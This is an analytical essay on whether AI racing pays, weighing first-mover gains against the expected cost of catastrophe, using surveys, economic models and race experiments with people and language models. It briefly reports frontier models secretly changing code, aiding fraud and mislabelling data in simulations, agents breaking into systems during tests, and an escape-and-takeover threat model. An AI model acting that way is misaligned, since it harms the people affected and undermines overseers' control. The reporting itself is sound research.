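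Even a small chance of a permanent lead has a large effect on *g*. Distant years count for less, so suppose a permanent lead is worth as much as 20 years of having AI to oneself. In the last row of the table, a 0.1% chance of such a lead raises *g* from 60 to 65. A 1% chance raises the expected lead from 3 months to 5.4 and *g* to 107, and a 5% chance raises *g* to 297. Two governments that agree about every benchmark and every company's revenue could therefore differ more than fourfold on what they gain by racing, if one puts the chance at 0.1% and the other at 5%.

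### From measured leads to a growth rate

If monthly value grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as additions of computing capacity, a three-month lead would have to shrink to about 36 days within a year to keep the racing stakes level. No measured lag between closed and open models has shrunk that much. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's range for the lag in hacking fell by roughly a third. Commercial racing stakes are therefore probably rising, unless leaders are keeping a much smaller share of the value than before.

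The growth rate of *g* is much harder to estimate. Computing capacity is only a rough stand-in for value, because companies build it in the hope of future sales. The lags compare the leaders with open models, while a company deciding whether to cut safety work is probably more worried about a rival a few weeks behind. *g* also depends just as heavily on how much cutting safety work raises the chance of winning, which the measurements leave out.

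For states, beliefs about the chance of a permanent lead could outweigh all of this. In the example, *g* would almost triple if a government raised its estimate of that chance from 1% to 5%, even with no change in revenues or measured lags.

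## How fast the expected cost of catastrophe is growing

Both the probability of a catastrophe and the harm it would do can grow as AI improves. But the catastrophe stakes, *c*, include only the danger that racing adds, which slowing down can avoid, so a higher total expected cost doesn't always strengthen the case against racing.

### Background risk and added risk

The table shows four invented situations, each with a catastrophe loss *D* of 1,000.

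| Situation | Chance of disaster at a careful pace | Chance of disaster when racing | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods are weak | 10% | 12% | 20 |
| Good methods exist but take time | 3% | 11% | 80 |
| Good methods exist and take no time | 3% | 4% | 10 |
| No method works | 40% | 41% | 10 |

From the first row to the second, the world becomes safer at either pace, but *c* quadruples because racing now means skipping precautions that would have worked. In the last row, the danger is greatest but *c* is small. A government that believed the last row would have good reason to want the technology banned, but little reason to want the race slowed.

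Hardly anyone measures how much risk haste adds. Nobody can repeat the AI race at a different speed to compare the results, and when a safeguard fails, it is often unclear whether haste was to blame. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted eleven months. A company with more time might have noticed sooner, or might have made the same mistake.

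Any measurement would also have to specify who slows down, because one company can remove less of the danger than the whole field. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes pacing across the whole field from pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict.

### What AI researchers expect

Most surveys cover the whole danger. The best-known, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied in autumn 2023. Each respondent saw one of the first three questions in the table, and nearly all also saw the last.

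| Question: how likely is it that... | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment? | 5% (16%) | 5% (16%) |
| human inability to control AI causes it? | 10% (21%) | 10% (19%) |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years? | Not asked | 5% (14%) |
| the long-run impact of human-level AI is extremely bad? | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |

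The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

The answers aren't fully consistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording evidently mattered. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

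Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe in the threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a slightly different criticism, that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%. That makes a biased sample less likely but doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the questions.

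In a larger survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the survey, in which a team at University College London questioned over 4,000 researchers. The two surveys are compatible, though they seem to point in opposite directions, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about harm that is already happening.

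Neither survey isolates the effect of racing. Grace and colleagues did ask respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current pace. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate of the risk from racing partly on this survey, although its questions about danger apply to any pace of progress.

Answers to the repeated survey questions show no upward trend. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 2022 to 2023. Over the same year, the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not yet released the results when it wrote its *FAQ*. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly perceive a danger, citing open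 letters, government actions and opinion polls. Many of those polls asked different questions at different times, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

The median could also stay flat while the danger grows. The questions cover all future AI, so a researcher who expected very powerful systems by 2050 would already have included their danger in a 2016 answer. If AI then improves on schedule, the annual risk can rise every year while the estimate of total risk stays at 5%. Detecting the increase would require asking about particular periods or levels of capability.

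### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The nearest thing to such a measurement is a survey from May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

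| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed on why speed is dangerous: it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

These medians also suggest that the risk rapid progress adds each year is highest at first and then declines. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, rapid progress adds about 0.2 percentage points a year until the end of 2030, 0.15 a year from then until 2050, and 0.08 a year for the rest of the century. This calculation is rough because the medians for different dates may come from different people.

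But the difference between the scenarios isn't *c*. It includes the danger of having such capable systems at all by 2030, no matter how carefully their developers built them, and no single company or state can choose between the two scenarios.

Cybercrime gives a growth rate for a smaller and more familiar harm. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The panel's experts expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The gap between the two forecasts grows from $6 billion in 2026 to $24 billion in 2031. That is about 32% a year, faster than either total grows.

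In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about the race itself. In late 2025 they had 272 experts estimate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, reading one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. This threshold is far lower than 10% of humanity, so the probabilities are much higher.

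| Source of catastrophe | Business as usual | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The ten-point drop in the last row may not equal the risk that racing adds, because the precautions could include measures that have nothing to do with speed, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ones. The categories also overlap, since a race would do much of its damage by producing dangerous capabilities or weapons.

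People who agree about the effect of speed can still disagree enormously about *c*. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI specialists and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, how likely four extreme events were, including a disaster on the scale of Covid. The specialists' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When told to assume that AI progress would triple in speed, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. Doubling the estimates, for example, would add more than 18 percentage points to the specialists' medians but less than half a point to the superforecasters'.

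Individual opinions vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It puts Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, at 20% and Amodei at 10–25%. These are personal judgements, collected second-hand, and people mean different things by "doom". Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is also a personal judgement.

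### What developers and officials reported in 2026

Developers' risk reports assess systems that already exist, so they can show change more directly. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, though not fully negligible, risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". The reasons included security incidents that summer, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

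The risk is clearly rising, but a change from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Test results can level off in this way while the danger keeps growing.

Outsiders have questioned the ratings too. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers AI automating research, and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support a rating of "very low". Among other problems, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic's August report rules out eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and that Anthropic infers too much from this.

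Mowshowitz credits the August report for estimating both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk they add given that other companies' models exist. The marginal risk is closer to what a model of the race needs, but it compares a world with Anthropic's models to one without them, rather than to one where Anthropic builds the same models more slowly. If five companies offered similar systems, each could truthfully call its marginal risk small, even if the five together were very dangerous.

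Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. In June the US government had suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described frontier models that secretly changed code, helped with fraud and mislabelled data in simulations the researchers had designed. This shows that such misaligned behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

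### Why the probability could fall

More capable systems can take on more work, which gives them more chances to fail, but they can also become less likely to fail each time. Suppose AI agents make 10 million risky decisions a year, and one in a billion leads to a disaster. The risk is then about 1% a year. If the number of decisions grows tenfold, the risk halves if better alignment makes each decision 20 times safer, but doubles if it makes each only five times safer.

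AI can also help defenders, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them, or by speeding up vaccine design. Stronger security would make it harder to steal a model and remove its safeguards. Saeri and colleagues point out that precautions built into a model can reduce several risks at once, because the same system might help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. But most of these measures take time, so they could move the situation from the first row of the invented table to the second, where there is less danger overall but a larger share of it is due to racing.

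People who think a catastrophe is unlikely often argue that several things would have to go wrong. A system would have to pursue a harmful goal, escape notice, gain enough resources and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. If each step has a 20% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.16%. The superforecasters in the METR study thought that technical and physical barriers, and people stepping in, would prevent the worst outcomes. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules long before 10% of humanity had died.

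These are good reasons for a low estimate today, but they don't imply that it will stay low. A system that gets better at one step will probably get better at the others. If the chance of each step rose from 20% to 60%, the chance of all four happening would rise 81-fold, from 0.16% to 13%. Someone whose estimate of the overall risk is very small could therefore expect it to grow faster than someone whose estimate is already 20%.

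More discussion may not settle the disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with differing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, so some may be dismissing arguments they haven't encountered. People who were already worried may also be more likely to study the subject.

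### Where the loss stops growing

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough, and that losing control of AI could be as severe as human extinction. The severity of a failure depends largely on the system's reach. A chatbot's mistake may harm one user, but the same mistake in a system that runs hospitals, banks and power grids could harm millions at once, especially if those services all depend on copies of one model.

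Forecasters expect that reach to grow. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale covers both good and bad effects, so a higher rating could reflect larger benefits as well as larger harms.

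The loss has a ceiling, though, if it counts only people who are alive. The next table uses a world population of 8 billion.

| Worst disaster the system could cause | Deaths | Chance added by racing | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys a city | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| Devastates a region | 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| Kills everyone | 8 billion | 1% | 80 million |
| Kills everyone, with power to spare | 8 billion | 1% | 80 million |
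| Kills everyone, and is harder to control | 8 billion | 2% | 160 million |

The expected cost grows 8,000-fold from the first row to the third, with no change in the probability. Beyond the third row, more power doesn't increase the loss, so the expected cost rises only if racing adds more to the probability of catastrophe. It can reach at most 100 times its third-row value, and only if racing turned complete safety into certain extinction. A prize that grew 2.5-fold a year would grow 100-fold in about five years, although comparing it with the expected cost means putting lives and money on one scale. A government that counts only its own citizens reaches the maximum loss even sooner.

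Counting future generations raises the maximum loss. If 100 million people would otherwise be born every year for the next 10,000 years, extinction also prevents a trillion future lives, and *D* is 126 times as large. A disaster that killed 99% of people but let humanity recover would then be far less bad than one that killed everyone. Once a system can cause extinction, however, making it more powerful still doesn't increase the possible loss, because that loss already includes all future generations.

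*D* would start to grow again if AI made the future longer or better, because there would be more to lose. If everyone shared that gain equally, no matter who built the technology first, it would raise *c* without raising the first-mover gain *g*.

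## Weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction

Economists compare money with lives by asking how much consumption people would give up to stay alive. This lets them measure the gains from advanced AI and the loss from a catastrophe in the same units. The two probably grow at different rates, because a rich person gains little from becoming richer but has a lot to lose by dying.

The economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Jones asks when a society should accept some chance of extinction in return for much faster growth. In his model, a single planner with no rivals decides, so the results don't show which risks competitors in a race would take.

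### The risk a prize can justify

US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For someone with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes. Jones therefore values a year of life at six years' consumption.

A utility function turns this into a score for each level of consumption *C*. Today's consumption is 1, and death scores 0. The coefficient of relative risk aversion sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

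- With a coefficient of 1, called logarithmic utility, the score is 6 + ln *C*. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.
- With a coefficient of 2, the score is 7 − 1/*C*. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the score never reaches 7.

Both formulas give life today a score of 6. Suppose a society can take a one-off gamble that kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise immediately raises consumption to *C*. It should accept if (1 − *p*) times the new score is more than 6. Under logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise in consumption raises the score to 8.3, so the society should accept any risk below 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for other values of *C*, using Jones's constants.

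| Consumption rises | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, no rise in consumption, however large, justifies more than a one-in-seven risk of extinction, and a tenfold rise justifies almost that much. If AI promised a hundredfold rise instead of a tenfold one, the acceptable risk would be about one percentage point higher.

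But the value of survival keeps rising as a society gets richer. In a society that is already ten times as rich, a year of life is worth 69 years of consumption at that higher level. With a coefficient of 2, that society shouldn't accept a risk above 1.4%, however large the further gain. Jones explains in slides from 2025 that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

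The choice of coefficient therefore matters more than the size of the economic gain. Macroeconomists commonly use values between 1 and 2. At 1.5, the ceiling is one in four. Jones finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility would justify almost any risk for unlimited consumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a coefficient above 1, but they warn that the same number describes how people spread consumption over time. It isn't obvious that it should also determine how much extinction risk humanity accepts.

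Countries could disagree even if they had the same coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, a country with half of today's US consumption would accept an extinction risk of up to 29% in exchange for unlimited consumption, while a country with twice today's US consumption would accept only 7%. A poorer rival may therefore accept risks that a richer one refuses.

### When to stop using a risky technology

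In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. The planner decides how long to use it, and it should stop when

value of a year of life = growth rate/hazard rate

AI use should continue until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10 years of consumption.

| Coefficient | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
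|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the hazard rate is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner shouldn't use AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both hazard rates for illustration, but the difference between them is small compared with the disagreement among experts.

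In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, firms continue until their profit growth falls to the hazard rate. Jones's rule gives the same stopping point if a year of life is worth only one year's consumption. At today's value of a year of life, society should stop while growth is still six times the hazard rate. A firm that considers only its profits will therefore go too far even without a rival.

### Longer lives and future generations

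The strongest reason in Jones's work for accepting a large risk is that AI might also cure diseases. In a second model, society makes a one-time choice to either adopt AI and face an immediate chance of extinction or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
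|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The first two columns are mostly lower than in the one-off gamble because people would become much richer even without AI. When the coefficient is 2 or 3, halving the death rate has a far larger effect than unlimited consumption, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. To a person who cares only about their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe.

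This argument is weaker as a case for haste, because the model compares AI now with no AI ever, whereas most proposals to slow the race would only delay AI. If AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of the population. Leaving aside lost consumption, a delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point for each year it lasts, or about five points for a ten-year pause.

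Jones acknowledges that waiting for AI to become safer could be better than adopting it immediately. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to study pauses directly. The original code had an error, and after correcting it in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the added weight makes extinction worse, so the acceptable risk falls. In one of Jones's examples with unlimited consumption and a coefficient of 2, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

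The second result follows from adding up everyone's welfare. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the population eventually doubles. A planner who counts only total welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for that doubling. The planner also treats a 10% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 10% of people for certain, though many people would consider the first worse. Jones notes that rejecting this equality could justify more caution.

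### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5–10% of output a year if the money removed the whole risk.

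Jones's main example assumes that spending is less effective, with a 1% risk over the next decade, of which money can remove at most half. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. In the March 2025 version, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best policy averaged 8.1% of output a year, but in a third of the runs it was to spend nothing.

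These figures look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at current output, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in units of one year's consumption. If both were measured in the same unit, even the first dollar spent in the main example would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

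Spending on safety would become worthwhile if the risk were above about 2.5%, if safety research were more effective, or if society gave future people some weight. A selfish society could still have good reason to spend heavily on safety, which is Jones's broader point. But the claim that spending 1% of output a year is justified in most cases holds only if the risk is higher or can be reduced more cheaply.

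### How faster growth could reduce the total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that if rich societies value survival more, getting rich sooner might make them safer.

Faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of catastrophe if the danger depends on which technologies exist and humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage before reaching a safe one. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year during the dangerous stage. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 4.9%. Stopping progress partway through the stage would be the worst choice, because the danger would continue every year until a catastrophe happened.

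The second step explains why a safe stage might come. A planner can give up some consumption to make technology safer. At first people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner accepts more danger as technology improves. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less and life is worth more, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

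In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1. Otherwise, extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner never reduces the danger fast enough. In an example with a coefficient of 1.5, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

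That is a small benefit, and it depends on speeding up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. An AI race might speed up AI much more than biosecurity or the science of controlling AI. Racers may also cut safety work. In the example, the hazard rate rises with the square of the share of possible consumption that society doesn't give up for safety. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent in danger, but if that share also rises from 50% to 71%, the hazard rate doubles and the benefit disappears.

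The result can also change if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than having it. Doubling the speed of development then leaves the total danger unchanged if running two risky experiments at once is as safe as running them one after the other. If doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous, the total danger doubles. A planner who responds with stricter safety rules can reverse this effect, but reckless racers would loosen them.

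Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, so they say their argument isn't a case against regulation. In a December 2025 version, they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it people have to choose between wealth and safety.

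### When losing means falling under a rival's power

In Jones's model and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, the planner faces no rivals. In a 2019 comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, Carl Shulman objected that states may build dangerous technology to avoid being conquered, no matter how rich they are.

The next table uses the same utility function, with a coefficient of 2, to calculate the largest risk of extinction a country would accept to be certain of winning instead of certain of losing. In the middle column, the loser consumes half as much as the winner. In the last column, the loser's consumption falls to half of today's level.

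| Winner's consumption compared with today | Loser gets half the winner's level | Loser falls to half of today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.7% | 23% |
| 10 times | 1.4% | 28% |
| 100 times | 0.1% | 28% |

As AI makes everyone richer, the stakes of winning the race shrink towards zero if the loser shares in the growth, but stay high if the loser is ruined. A high coefficient of risk aversion therefore doesn't always favour caution, because it reduces the value of extra wealth but makes avoiding poverty more important.

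Power may not lose its value at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a number that measures how hostile they are. If that number is 1 and both sides become ten times as capable, a lead of 2 becomes 20 and is worth ten times as much. A state that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so both choose less safety than would be best for the world. The formula leaves out the chance that neither side survives, the risk that restrains Jones's planner.

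*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, models rivalry and survival together by combining Jones's logarithmic utility with the race of Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, each unit of AI use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The more capable team wins, and the loser gets a fixed share of the winner's consumption. The leader uses just enough AI to make overtaking too risky for the follower.

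Suppose the loser gets 70% of what the winner gets, and the leader is 1.8 units ahead. A planner would stop after 40 units, with a 67% chance of survival. The race continues to about 140 units, which lowers that chance to 25%. Survivors are about a million times as rich as people today, but both teams would have been better off if neither had used AI. With a lead of at least 3.6 units, the leader can stop where the planner would and still win.

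Currie's most surprising result is that a larger prize can make the race safer. By his formula, if each unit of AI use raised consumption by 20% instead of 10%, the race would stop after 70 units, with a 50% chance of survival. Both teams would get rich sooner, so the follower would have less reason to risk everything for the remaining 30%. A higher risk per unit can also make the race safer. If each unit carried a 2% risk instead of 1%, the race would stop after about 41 units, with a 44% chance of survival.

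Both results depend on the loser keeping a fixed share. Currie thinks losing might not be ruinous, and notes that by 1980 Japan's output per person was about 77% of America's, despite its defeat in the Second World War. But he finds it hard to imagine that an American promise of enough growth for everyone would persuade China to give up the race. If the loser instead fell to half of today's consumption, however rich the winner became, the follower in his example would not give up at any level of AI use.

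## How people and language models weigh a visible rival against an uncertain disaster

A minister or chief executive acts on what *g* and *c* appear to be. The disaster is easy to underrate because the gains from racing are more certain and usually come sooner, and because a rival's lead is easier to see than a small probability.

### Certainty, visibility and timing

In the first numerical example, a state that speeds up alone gains 16 but adds 20 in expected harm. Speeding up changes the winner in 20 races out of 100 and causes a disaster in only 4. An official who ignores any chance below 5% would therefore count all of the gain and none of the harm. Experience could encourage the same mistake. After ten such decisions, there is an 89% chance that speeding up has won the state at least one race and a 66% chance that it has caused no disaster.

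A rival's lead shows up in test scores and products within days or weeks, but a 4% risk of catastrophe is much harder to see. Nobody can rehearse a real catastrophe. Even if researchers could safely repeat the decision 100 times, a true risk of 4% would still have a 23% chance of producing two disasters or fewer, which is about what they would expect from a risk of 2%. The difference matters because at 2%, *c* is only 10 and the state should race.

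The effect of timing depends on how quickly people discount the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite an average discount rate of about 33% a year in experiments on individuals and about 5% in macroeconomic models. The table shows the discounted value of an expected harm of 20 when the state receives its gain of 16.

| Harm comes later by | No discounting | 5% a year | 33% a year |
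|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 years | 20 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 20 | 12.3 | 1.2 |

Discounting makes the larger harm count for less than the gain if the harm comes more than about four and a half years later at an annual discount rate of 5%, or more than nine months later at 33%.

If the delay before the disaster stays the same, discounting makes *c* smaller but doesn't slow its growth. In the earlier invented example where the danger grows faster than the prize, discounting over a ten-year delay would make *c* overtake *g* 1.6 years later at a rate of 5%, and 9.5 years later at 33%. If the disaster comes closer as AI improves, the discounted harm grows faster than the undiscounted harm. At 33%, shortening the delay from ten years to five roughly quadruples the discounted harm, even if the risk and the loss haven't changed.

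### Whether fear makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner argue that believing in the danger can make people care less about the future. Someone who may die soon has less reason to save but can still save for their children, whereas extinction would leave no one to inherit. In their model, if the population is constant and people value their descendants' welfare as much as their own, ordinary mortality drops out of the discount rate and only the risk of extinction remains. A benefit 50 years away keeps 61% of its value if that risk is 1% a year, but only 8% if it is 5% a year.

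They conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. They allow that people might still support a measure they believed would lower the risk, because they could then lower their estimate of the danger too. This is a large exception, since lowering the risk is the purpose of a pause or a safety programme.

The argument also assumes that the danger never passes. If humanity faces a 5% risk every year indefinitely, it can expect to last about 20 more years, so preventing a separate one-off risk of 5% today saves one year on average. If the yearly risk afterwards is 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and preventing the same one-off risk saves 50. People who see the AI race as a short dangerous period therefore have much more reason to work on getting through it safely.

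Impatience also reduces the value of winning if the benefits arrive over decades. It favours racing only to the extent that the gains come before the harm. Growiec and Prettner derive their result from a model, so it is not yet known whether people who become alarmed about AI actually start to care less about the future.

### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment in which people played a version of the evolutionary race game. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

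Players competed in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round they chose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The unsafe step also earned more points immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

As in the evolutionary game, only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of unsafe steps the winner had taken, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous moves, the state of the race and the risk they had built up.

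The table shows the expected points for a player who keeps the same pace throughout, then how often people chose the unsafe step after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

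At 90%, two players who were always safe could expect £1.18 each, while two who were always unsafe could expect £0.14 each. If players had to commit to one pace, they should have chosen safety at 60% only if they were at least 68% sure that their rival would too, but at 90% they needed to be only 3% sure. Yet people took unsafe steps about equally often in both groups.

Domingos and Han registered the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance and found no significant difference. They later added the 10% group, which chose the unsafe step about eight percentage points more often, a statistically significant difference in a simple comparison. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the effect, but the averages are clear.

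Even that effect is uncertain, because the 10% group was recruited later and differed in makeup from the other groups. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. When the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the stated risk no longer had a significant effect.

The rival's last move had a much clearer effect. A player's odds of taking an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just taken one. For example, a player with a 45% chance of choosing the unsafe step after a safe move by the rival would have a 66% chance after an unsafe move.

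The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to make another.

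Domingos and Han examined rivals' moves and race position only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the associations they found may not be causal. They also measured each player's appetite for risk with a separate choice among gambles, but this measure didn't predict who would play unsafely.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models, most of them small, cheap versions from the leading companies, and compared their choices with people's. The next table shows how often people and five of the models chose the unsafe step.

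| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
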